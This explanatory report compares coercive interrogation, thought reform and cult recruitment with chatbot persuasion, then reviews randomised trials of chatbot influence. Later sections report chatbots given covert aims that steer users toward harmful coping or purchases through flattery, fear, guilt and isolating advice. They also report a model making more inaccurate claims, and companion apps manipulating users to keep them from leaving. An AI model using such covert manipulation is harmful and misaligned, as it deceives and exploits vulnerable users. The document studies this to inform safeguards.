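On tape 18 the officers suggested that he had been too drugged to know whether he had stabbed her. "I might have done, I might have done," he said. On tape 19 he said he had stabbed her, then immediately changed his account and said he had punched her in the face. A jury convicted him and two other men in 1990. The Court of Appeal quashed all three convictions in 1992, and in 2003 another man, Jeffrey Gafoor, admitted the murder.

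Miller clearly came to doubt his memory, but it is less clear what he believed by the end. The judges noted that he wanted to finish the questioning, which suggests compliance. But two women who visited him in prison six days later testified that he told them he had walked in on the attack and run away. He denied saying so. If he did say it, he may have still believed he had been there after the interviews ended, since neither visitor was interrogating him. BBC News' *Lynette White boyfriend Stephen Miller 'forced to lie'* reported that prosecutors in a later trial of former police officers argued that he had come to believe it. The trial collapsed without convictions.

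Miller had an IQ of 75 and a reading age of eight. The judges thought the interviews would have made confessions unreliable even from a suspect of normal mental capacity, but his case can't show how such a person would have responded.

### Time, calm and how long the belief lasts

Gudjonsson and colleagues suggest that a suspect typically needs time, a drop in stress and supporting conditions, such as isolation in a cell, to come to believe and remember a suggested event. A man who is being shouted at may only be trying to hold out, but once the shouting stops, he can start to wonder whether the officers might be right. Miller's doubts partly fit this pattern because they appeared when gentler officers took over. But he was still crying and in custody, so his stress had eased without ending. The suggestion comes from case histories, and an experiment to test it would have to vary the delay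 and the drop in stress separately.

Gudjonsson describes five stages in a suspect's false belief that he committed a crime. First, something such as a claim that he was drunk makes the suspect distrust his memory. He then finds it plausible that he committed the crime, accepts that he may have done so, and builds an account of it, often with help from the police. In the last stage, the confusion clears and he usually retracts his confession. Most of these beliefs last only hours, though some have lasted months or years.

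Leo and the sociologist Richard Ofshe argue that "internalised" is the wrong word, because ordinary interrogation produces only temporary and unstable beliefs. Gudjonsson largely agrees. He says most suspects accept that they may have committed the crime, or probably did, without ever being fully convinced, but he makes an exception for extreme pressure. In the 1970s, Icelandic police investigating two disappearances held three men in solitary confinement for more than 600 days each and questioned one of them for 340 hours. Kassin and colleagues report that five of the six people convicted came to distrust their memories profoundly and made internalised confessions that lasted between a month and several years. Two of the six people wrongly convicted of a murder in Beatrice, Nebraska, still had vivid "memories" of it when DNA cleared them 20 years later.

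Much of this account depends on the judgement of one man, Gudjonsson, who devised the suggestibility scale, testified for Miller and advised the Icelandic inquiry. Readers can check parts of his account of Miller against the recordings and court findings, but these can't establish what a suspect privately believed.

### Thought reform and religious conversion

In the 1950s several writers claimed that governments and religious movements could replace a person's whole outlook. One was William Sargant, a British psychiatrist who had treated soldiers for breakdowns in the Second World War. In *Battle for the Mind* (1957) he argued that intense emotion can exhaust the brain until old beliefs give way and new ones take hold, and he used this idea to explain political confessions and the conversions at John Wesley's revival meetings. His theory closely resembles the claim that distress makes people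 easier to persuade, but his evidence was mostly clinical observation, history and an analogy with Ivan Pavlov's dogs.

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform" in communist China. In his 1961 book, he described prisons where cellmates and officials attacked a prisoner's character for weeks, demanded confessions, and then suddenly offered leniency. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who studied prisoners released from Korea and China, called the process coercive persuasion. He divided it into "unfreezing" a person's existing beliefs, changing them, and "refreezing" the new ones with support from others.

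In the cases Lifton and Schein studied, even years of control over prisoners' food, sleep and company mostly produced compliance rather than conversion. Only a small minority of Lifton's Western subjects still seemed converted after their release, and Schein found that prisoners collaborated far more often than they changed their politics. Of the several thousand Americans who survived captivity in Korea, 21 refused to go home.

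In the 1970s, critics of new religious movements applied these ideas to groups whose recruits were free to leave. The Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, invited people to residential workshops with long lectures and constant friendly attention. The British sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended its workshops around London in 1979. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she reported that roughly one in ten joined for more than a week, and that no more than about one in twenty were still full-time members two years later.

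Barker's figures rule out an irresistible technique, but not a weaker influence on some guests. Nobody knows how many would have joined a similar group without the workshop. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that critics of the brainwashing idea were wrong to focus on recruitment, because intense indoctrination serves to make committed members afraid to leave. The high turnover in Barker's figures is evidence against this for the typical recruit, though it could still be true of the few who stayed.

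The dispute also reached professional bodies and courts. The psychologist Margaret Singer led a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion, but in 1987 a board of the American Psychological Association rejected its report for lacking scientific rigour. The board said it lacked the information to take a position on the issue itself. In 1990 a federal court in California excluded testimony by Singer and Ofshe that a religious group had overborne a defendant's will. Supporters of Singer's view could point to former members who described fear, exhaustion and isolation from their families. Opponents replied that people who leave a group under pressure from relatives may reinterpret what happened to them.

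Distress may have influenced who joined the Unification Church. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter surveyed 237 of its members in the United States, who recalled more distress before they joined than they felt as members. But converts have reason to remember their old lives as unhappy, and the survey did not include people who were equally unhappy but never joined. Barker found that the people who seemed most easily led tended not to join, or to leave quickly.

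### Custody compared with chat

| Condition | Police interrogation | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Police separate the suspect from family and friends | Shared, if the user is alone or has withdrawn from others |
| Repetition | Officers reject denials and ask again | Shared, with no limit on patience |
| Trust | A gentler officer wins the suspect's confidence | Shared, if the user confides in it |
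| Long sessions | Many hours, at times the police choose | Shared, but the user can stop |
| False evidence | Lawful in the United States | Shared, through invention or error |
| Custody and physical control | Police control the exits, food and sleep | Absent |
| Threat of punishment | Prison or longer solitary confinement | Absent, though it can describe frightening consequences |

The missing conditions matter most for compliance. A suspect who knows he is innocent may confess to go home, but a chatbot user can close the window. Being free to leave also lets her sleep, see friends and hear other opinions, which a prisoner cannot do while his doubts grow. This is a strong reason to expect chat to have weaker effects than interrogation, and Barker's figures on people who were free to leave support that expectation.

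People also seem able to form false beliefs without being in custody. After months of psychotherapy, a woman named Sheri Storm "remembered" that her father had sexually abused her and forced her into satanic rituals. She later realised that none of it had happened. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, which describes her case, adds that other clients of the same therapist had similar memories, and that asking people to imagine an event can make them more confident that it took place. Storm was not trying to escape a threat, but she spent many sessions talking to someone she trusted about something she was unsure of. Someone trying to understand an unhappy childhood could do the same with a chatbot.

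Isolation may also work differently in chat. Kassin and colleagues point out that people under stress look for company, so isolation gives a suspect a stronger motive to escape the interrogation. A lonely user may instead keep talking to a chatbot because it relieves her loneliness.

False evidence is the other shared condition with strong experimental support. In 1996 Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. When a supposed witness backed up the accusation, 94% signed a confession, compared with 48% without one, and some came to believe they had pressed the key. In 2009 Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade showed people doctored video of themselves taking money from the bank in a gambling task. All of them confessed, and most believed they had done it. These were minor acts that anyone might commit by accident, and Gudjonsson notes that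 people need more convincing to accept that they did something serious. A user might believe a chatbot that wrongly "reminds" her that she once called her husband cruel, but reject a claim that she had attacked him.

### What protects people

A third party can help by supplying what the questioner leaves out. In the Icelandic investigation, police also arrested four men connected with a Reykjavík club and held them for months. The men had ready access to their lawyers, and none confessed. They may have differed in other ways from the six people who were convicted, so access to lawyers may not fully explain why they didn't confess.

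Having another person present is not enough to protect a suspect, as Miller's solicitor showed. English law also requires an "appropriate adult" to support children and vulnerable suspects. The Justice Gap describes an appropriate adult who said she had not understood her role and had herself felt manipulated by the police and "in a trance". Similarly, a friend who reads a user's worrying conversation with an AI system would need to be willing to question it, and might also be taken in.

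People who feel safe may also decline protection. In an experiment by Kassin and Rebecca Norwick, 81% of innocent participants gave up their right to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent said they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. A user who thinks she is only chatting with an AI system has even less reason to ask for a second opinion.

Other safeguards change how police question suspects. Since the 1990s, police in England and Wales have used a method that relies on open questions and tests the answers against other evidence. The law there also gives detained suspects eight hours of continuous rest in every 24 and requires police to record interviews. The recordings let the appeal judges hear the officers bullying Miller, though they did not prevent the bullying. Many chatbots keep a similar record, which a user can reread after a night's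 sleep or show to someone else.

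## Trials of what makes chatbots persuasive

In randomised trials involving tens of thousands of people, one conversation with a chatbot moved participants an average of roughly 9 to 14 points out of 100 towards the view it was promoting. Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, accounted for more of this shift than stories or emotional appeals. But facts had no such advantage when the chatbot was trying to get people to act. The participants were paid volunteers, and they mostly discussed public affairs.

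### How the trials work

In a typical trial, a participant rates how far she agrees with a political statement, from 0 to 100. She then chats by text for about ten minutes with a language model that researchers have told to argue for the statement, and rates it again. Other people, chosen at random, talk to a model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The researchers fit an equation of roughly this form to everyone's ratings:

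second rating = a + b × first rating + c × chatbot

Here "chatbot" is 1 for people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 0 for everyone else, so c is the average number of points the persuasion added. Including the first rating makes the estimate of c more precise, because people's opinions usually differ at the start by much more than a chatbot changes them.

Effects from different trials are hard to compare. In some, the chatbot argues for a fixed statement that many participants already accept. In others, it always argues against the participant's own view, which leaves more room for change.

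The basic design measures the effect of the whole conversation. To find out which part matters, researchers randomly vary the chatbot's instructions and compare the results.

### Chatbots against expert humans

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, has led several of the largest trials. One of them, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders, some of whom could win £1,000. The analysis covered 16,088 conversations in which 4,055 people discussed one of ten British policy questions, without being told whether their partner was human. This table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

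| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The two columns in each row add up to the effect of the AI systems, about 13 or 14 points. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

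The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed an AI system down and limited its messages to human length, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

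This restriction removed more than facts. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, and their ratings of how well their partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7 points. A shorter reply has less room for both evidence and sympathy.

The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The humans chose their own approach, though, and may have turned to stories when they had few facts to offer. The researchers told every AI system in these policy debates to provide information, so this trial did not test how persuasive an emotional chatbot would be.

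### Eight ways of arguing about politics

An earlier trial, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), did compare different approaches. It had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each model received one of eight instructions at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to provide facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, show that other people agreed, or draw out the person's views before arguing, which political campaigners call deep canvassing.

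The instruction to provide facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The second-best instruction beat the plain one by only 1.4 points, so storytelling must have been at least 0.9 points less effective than facts. Deep canvassing and appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

Of these methods, deep canvassing and storytelling come closest to winning someone's confidence or moving them emotionally. Their results suggest that a chatbot gains little from a sympathetic manner if it presents less evidence as a result. But none of the eight instructions told the model to frighten people, make them feel guilty or use a feeling they already had.

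To make chatbots more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, they used it to pick the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models and 0.6 points to that of models already refined by leading companies. The method could have selected emotional replies if those worked. In the freely available models, it raised the number of checkable claims by about one per conversation. This is only weak evidence against emotional appeals, since all the candidates came from the same instruction and may have been similar in tone.

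The 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive features had an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

### What the chatbot knew about the person

Personalisation had a much smaller effect than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models a participant's first rating and written reasons for it. Other versions also used details such as age, gender, education and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) and no more than one point in any version. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect without personalisation at 8.5 points, so personalisation increased it by about 5%.

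This comparison doesn't show how much more persuasive a chatbot could be if it knew that someone was frightened. A person's age and party are poor guides to how they feel at a given moment. Even the unpersonalised chatbots could respond to what participants wrote during the conversation, so the comparison measures only the added effect of background information.

### Taking the facts out

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which parts of a conversation make people give up conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed and why they believed it. A model summarised the belief in one statement, which participants rated before and after a chatbot argued against it. The main analysis included only people who rated the statement at 50 or above.

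The first experiment had 1,290 participants. In the standard version, their average rating fell from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the chatbot would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
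| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Chatbot told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, then used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the believer to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. This approach probably accounts for only part of the 3.8-point fall in belief, because in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points even among people who had only chatted about something unrelated, compared with 14.6 points in the standard version.

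Costello and colleagues also rated what the chatbot did in its opening message and compared the ratings with the change in belief. Larger changes were associated with more factual rebuttal, but not with more rapport, stories or appeals to empathy. Because they did not randomly assign these features individually, this is weaker evidence than the results in the table.

The experiment could only have detected differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half the standard effect, so rapport or apparent neutrality could still contribute modestly. It also didn't compare facts and emotion fairly, because the chatbot that appealed to emotion could not use any reasoning. That chatbot mostly appealed to sympathy for strangers and seldom mentioned how the theory might affect the believer. A chatbot that told a frightened believer how much calmer she would feel without the theory might do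 better, particularly if it could also give reasons.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in a 2025 election study by Hause Lin and colleagues, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes. Costello and colleagues report that in the same project's Canadian and Polish trials, chatbots that had to argue without facts were far less persuasive.

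### Following a belief through the conversation

Most trials record a belief only at the start and end, so they can't show which message changed it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief in a claim again after every message from the chatbot. Another model scored each message from 0 to 2 for its use of logic, emotion and authority.

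Among 32 people in the main group, those who received more emotional messages did not change their beliefs noticeably more by the end. The estimate was close to zero, but a sample this small can't rule out an effect of around 10 points in either direction. An older set of 750 conversations also showed no clear link between emotional messages and belief change. Logical appeals had no clear link to persuasion in either set, and appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion in both. These results therefore don't show that either emotion or facts made the chatbots more persuasive. If nearly every message contained a logical argument, there may have been too little variation to detect the effect of logic.

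Another result suggests that emotion may matter for some people. Moore and colleagues grouped 84 people by how their beliefs changed over time. About half hardly changed their beliefs, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted. Those who had received more emotional messages were more likely to be in the second group.

We would expect this pattern if emotional messages produced quick shifts that then faded. However, the researchers did not control how emotional each conversation was, so the chatbot may have responded more emotionally to people who were already wavering or had written about their feelings. Although the ratings came after every message, the main analysis used each conversation's average emotional score, so it doesn't show what happened immediately after an emotional appeal.

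### Claims that do not have to be true

In the 2025 trial, the instruction that made chatbots most persuasive, which was to use facts, also made some models less accurate. When given this instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

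Making false claims did not in itself seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when it was told to use real information. The number of claims seems to matter more than their truth. In the comparison with experts, the total number of claims each group made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to spot false claims. They were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false (r = 0.05).

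More claims persuade people more, possibly because each one adds a little or because a longer list is more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also judge the strength of the case by the length of the list. If that is the main reason, someone exhausted or preoccupied could be especially vulnerable to a long, confident reply, even one with no emotional content.

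Hackenburg and colleagues argue against this. Beliefs that people adopt without much thought tend to fade quickly, yet the AI systems' effects lasted at least as well as those of the slower human persuaders. This argument has limited force because nearly all of both effects had disappeared by the time the researchers checked.

The same methods can make people believe something false. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another 2026 study, led by Thomas Costello, in which language models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. A chatbot can therefore manipulate people with apparent facts, without appealing to their emotions.

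### Getting people to act

Getting people to act turned out to be quite different from changing their opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and child poverty. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. Talking to the chatbot raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

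The second experiment compared eight strategies. An emotional one tried to arouse empathy and moral outrage, and another asked people to imagine regretting that they had done nothing. Others helped people plan when and how to act, or led them from small commitments to larger ones. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points. Combining all the strategies added 23.7 points. The emotional strategy added between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so it did at least as well as facts and possibly a little better.

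The strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero in both experiments. The first experiment compared only 15 versions of the conversation and the second only eight, so a moderate correlation remains possible. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

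Somebody in distress may be in the same position as the supporters. A woman who already suspects that her friends have dropped her could block their numbers without forming any new belief. A chatbot would only have to persuade her to act on the suspicion, and experiments that measure beliefs would record little or no change.

Facts can prompt action when they concern the action itself. In the last experiment of the comparison with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who heard from an AI system what individual donations achieve gave about 21p more than people who had chatted about something else. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity, increased donations by about 7p. Participants also rated the AI system as more emotionally moving than the canvassers. However, they rated it higher on everything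 the researchers asked about, so the emotional rating may only reflect that it had convinced them.

These were small, respectable acts that took a minute or two. It is uncertain whether a chatbot could persuade people as easily to make a larger sacrifice.

### Moral judgements

Facts may also matter less when people judge how wrong something is. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 healthy young adults in Hong Kong to judge short scenarios, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Participants rated each act on a nine-point scale, with higher ratings meaning more immoral. Each person discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that argued for a harsher or milder judgement, and four with a neutral one.

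| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (same 47 people) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Harsher judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Teng and colleagues report that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but their results better support the claim that the changes lasted. The averages did move slightly further in the chatbot's direction, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant for either aim. The fall of 0.17 after the milder arguments was also the same size as the fall after neutral conversations.

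The chatbot argued for a milder judgement when a person's rating was high and a harsher one when it was low, so it always pushed towards the middle. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this out as the explanation, but a larger trial with the direction chosen at random would be more convincing.

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, though people could notice it and still like the chatbot. The trial did not compare factual with emotional arguments, so it shows that chatbots can shift moral judgements but not how they do it.

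### How long the changes last

| What people discussed | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | 2 weeks | No significant fading |
| British politics | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| Conspiracy theories | 2 months | Little or no fading |
| British policies | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Donations to charity | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

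Costello and colleagues take the conspiracy result from their own 2024 study. Scientific American reported that many participants in Lin and colleagues' election trials still felt persuaded after a month.

The comparison with experts had the longest follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies. By then, the AI systems' effect had shrunk to about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

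The two results on politics are consistent with a change in opinion that fades over months. The change in conspiracy beliefs seems to have lasted longer, perhaps because the chatbot answered the specific reasons each person gave for believing the theory. The trials also differed in participants and models, so the topic may not explain the difference.

Changes that last for weeks are hard to explain as mere compliance, so chatbots do change what at least some people believe. But these people were in ordinary moods when their beliefs changed, so the results don't show how long a belief adopted in fear or exhaustion would last.

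### Paid volunteers and people in crisis

Most of these participants were recruited through websites that pay people to take part in research, often about £12 an hour. Several trials turned away people who wrote carelessly or failed attention checks. This screening helps researchers get good data, but it also excludes people who are too tired or upset to concentrate. None of the trials randomly assigned anyone to a distressing experience, so they cannot show how distress affects a chatbot's persuasiveness.

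Emotional appeals may also have had little effect because the participants were not emotionally vulnerable. Telling a man that only the chatbot understands him is unlikely to sway him much if he has just had lunch with friends and is answering questions about voting reform. The weak results for stories and sympathy are good evidence about people like him, but much poorer evidence about a widower who has spoken to nobody all week.

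Facts could also affect distressed people differently. Someone who cannot concentrate may lose track of 37 claims and keep her view, or she may give in because there are too many to answer. The mood experiments with distracted listeners make either outcome plausible.

The study by Moore and colleagues came closest to the subjects people bring to chatbots in private. In one part of it, 106 people each named a real decision they were facing, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and a chatbot argued against the way they were leaning. It moved them significantly more than an unrelated conversation moved other participants. But the researchers did not select people in distress or test whether the chatbot used participants' feelings to persuade them.

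The trials also involved strangers who usually talked once, for 15 minutes or less. Both teams led by Hackenburg in 2026 doubt that many people would sit through such conversations about politics without being paid. That limits political persuasion, but it matters less for a user who opens the same chatbot every night because she wants company. She already gives it her time and attention, and an opinion that had begun to fade could come up again the next evening.

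## Trials of chatbots instructed to manipulate

Several research teams have given chatbots a hidden aim, such as steering someone towards a bad purchase or a harmful way of coping with a quarrel. The chatbots often succeeded, and they usually did about as well without explicit instructions to use psychological tactics. In the largest trial, conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs. None of the trials compared distressed people with calm ones, so they don't show whether distress makes people easier to manipulate.

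### Hidden aims and comparison groups

Google DeepMind ran the largest of these programmes, in which Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India for nine experiments on public policy, finance and health. In the health experiments, participants read about two invented food supplements, one of which was more effective but had a higher risk of side effects, and rated their preference between them on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed the choice with the model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges before rating their preference again.

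The researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as promoting one of the supplements. In one version they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to invent information or deceive the participant. A third group of participants read flip cards that favoured one side instead of talking to the model.

Because the cards were persuasive too, comparing them with the chatbot measures what a conversation adds to reading one-sided text, not the chatbot's whole effect. Comparing the two chatbots is more informative about manipulation, but only one of them was instructed to be honest, so any difference could come from false claims as well as from the tactics.

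A smaller trial, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), dealt more directly with emotional problems. It randomly assigned 233 people to emotional or financial scenarios. The emotional ones concerned low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Participants imagined being the person in each scenario and rated four ways of coping on a ten-point scale. One was to take practical steps and seek support. The other three, which research has linked to worse mental health, were to withdraw, to vent without reflecting and to blame oneself.

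Participants then discussed the problem with one of three versions of GPT-4o and rated the options again. The first version was neutral and tried to help. The second had the hidden aim of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and its instructions awarded it points for doing so. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulative tactics from psychological research.

Shen and colleagues ran an experiment called PUPPET with 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant picked an everyday question from a list, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with an AI system for five to ten exchanges. The system had a harmful hidden aim in two of the six groups, a beneficial hidden aim in two, and no hidden aim in two. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics in the four groups with a hidden aim. It received a profile of the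 participant in half of the groups.

### What the tactics added

This table shows how often people in Sabour and colleagues' trial changed their preferred option after the conversation.

| Change of preference | Neutral chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional scenarios, to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional scenarios, towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
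| Financial scenarios, to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial scenarios, towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures (35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim), but the conclusion is the same. A change "to a harmful option" includes switching from one harmful option to another, so not everyone who made such a change had started with the best option.

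The manipulative chatbots were better at making a bad option attractive than at discrediting the good one. In the emotional scenarios, the chatbot with only a hidden aim raised the average rating of the option it was promoting from 5.8 to 7.2, while the rating of the best option hardly changed (6.9 to 6.7). The neutral chatbot raised the best option's rating from 7.2 to 8.3, so part of the harm from the manipulative chatbots was that people missed out on good advice.

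Adding the list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people changed their preference. However, the chatbot without the list was also set up to manipulate. Its instructions were to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and personality, including any weaknesses, before choosing a strategy. The result suggests that a capable model doesn't need a list of tactics, but it doesn't show that the tactics are useless.

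Google DeepMind's results were more mixed. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs more often than the flip cards, with no significant difference between the two versions. On finance, the version told to use manipulative tactics strengthened people's existing views more often but was no better at making them switch sides. On health, it did make more people switch sides. Akbulut and colleagues counted how many people changed their views, not how many points they moved, so we cannot directly compare these results with the averages from other trials.

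In the health experiments, the chatbot that wasn't told to use manipulative tactics strengthened people's beliefs less often than the flip cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews by other people. Safety training may also have made the chatbot less engaging on health, since participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there than on the other two subjects.

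Shen and colleagues applied four published methods for detecting manipulation, deception or persuasiveness to the PUPPET conversations, then compared the results with how far each person's rating had moved. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.14, for a general score of how persuasive the conversation was. Conversations full of recognisable tactics were therefore not noticeably more likely to change someone's belief.

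This comparison counted movement away from the chatbot's view the same as movement toward it. Ratings also changed little overall, rising by an average of 3.3 points across all six groups, with a standard deviation of about 22 and a median change near zero.

Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. This suggests that the conversations contained clues the detection methods missed. But the models also saw each person's first rating, which by itself limits how far the second can move.

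### Fear, guilt and pleasure

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the public policy conversations. The chatbot used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal and told not to deceive. A chatbot can therefore use manipulative tactics without being told to. The most common tactics were appealing to fear, appealing to guilt, and disparaging other people or groups.

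People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged others or made the user doubt their surroundings. None of the tactics was significantly associated with whether people acted, for example by agreeing to sign a petition.

The chatbot may have used fear and guilt mostly when participants were already resisting its other arguments, so these tactics may not have caused the weaker results. Frightening messages helped somewhat in the randomised experiments described earlier, which are better evidence of cause and effect. Still, Google DeepMind's result suggests that frightening people is not an especially powerful technique for a chatbot.

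In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, the chatbot with the list of tactics tried to make the harmful option feel pleasant or rewarding in 45.8% of its replies. It used charm or flattery in another 15.3%, guilt in 5.1%, and a false sense of urgency in 0.3%.

These counts depend on what the researchers looked for. Google DeepMind's eight tactics did not include flattery, and Sabour and colleagues' list had no category for fear, so we can't tell from the two trials whether chatbots generally frighten people more often than they please them. The trials do show that a chatbot can steer someone with an emotional problem while being consistently pleasant. For example, if a woman asked what to do after quarrelling with a friend, a chatbot instructed to isolate her could say that she deserves a rest from difficult people. This would probably feel kinder than advice to ring the friend and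 apologise.

Participants seldom seemed to notice the manipulation in these scenarios. When Sabour and colleagues asked for general impressions, about 8% of those whose chatbot had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with about 10% of those whose chatbot also had the list and about 3% of those with the neutral chatbot. The researchers did not ask directly about manipulation, so some people may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

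In a small trial reported in *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) compared emotional pressure with neutral wording. They gave 120 people twelve tasks with responses from a language model. Some responses used "emotional urgency", meaning fear, scarcity or time pressure, while others appealed to authority, popularity or the good of others. On a vulnerability index from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.53 for emotional urgency, 0.22 for neutral wording and 0.58 for appeals to authority.

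However, the index combines compliance and trust with emotional reactivity, so a frightening response could raise a person's score by upsetting her even if she didn't believe it. Asif and colleagues also report that the effects persisted for a week, with a persistence score of 0.57 after emotional urgency. But neutral wording, which contained no manipulation, scored 0.32, so the score must also reflect something else. The paper also gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for what appears to be the same relationship between the strength of the manipulation and the index. The study is weak evidence that emotional pressure changes beliefs.

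### Keeping people in the conversation

Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions and advertising, which gives their makers a reason to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say farewell, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers then judged whether the companion's reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

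The share of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, while Flourish, a wellbeing app, produced none. The average was 37.4% across the five apps that used such tactics, or 31% with Flourish included. The paper's discussion rounds the figure up to "nearly half". *The Prompt* (HBS AI Institute, 2026), a later account of the work, gives "over one-third", which is closer to the data. The researchers had not instructed these apps to manipulate users, and the audit doesn't show whether the companies had.

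To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion gave one of six prepared replies. People could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| The companion's reply | Further messages sent | Further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hinted that it had something more to say | 3.60 | 98 |
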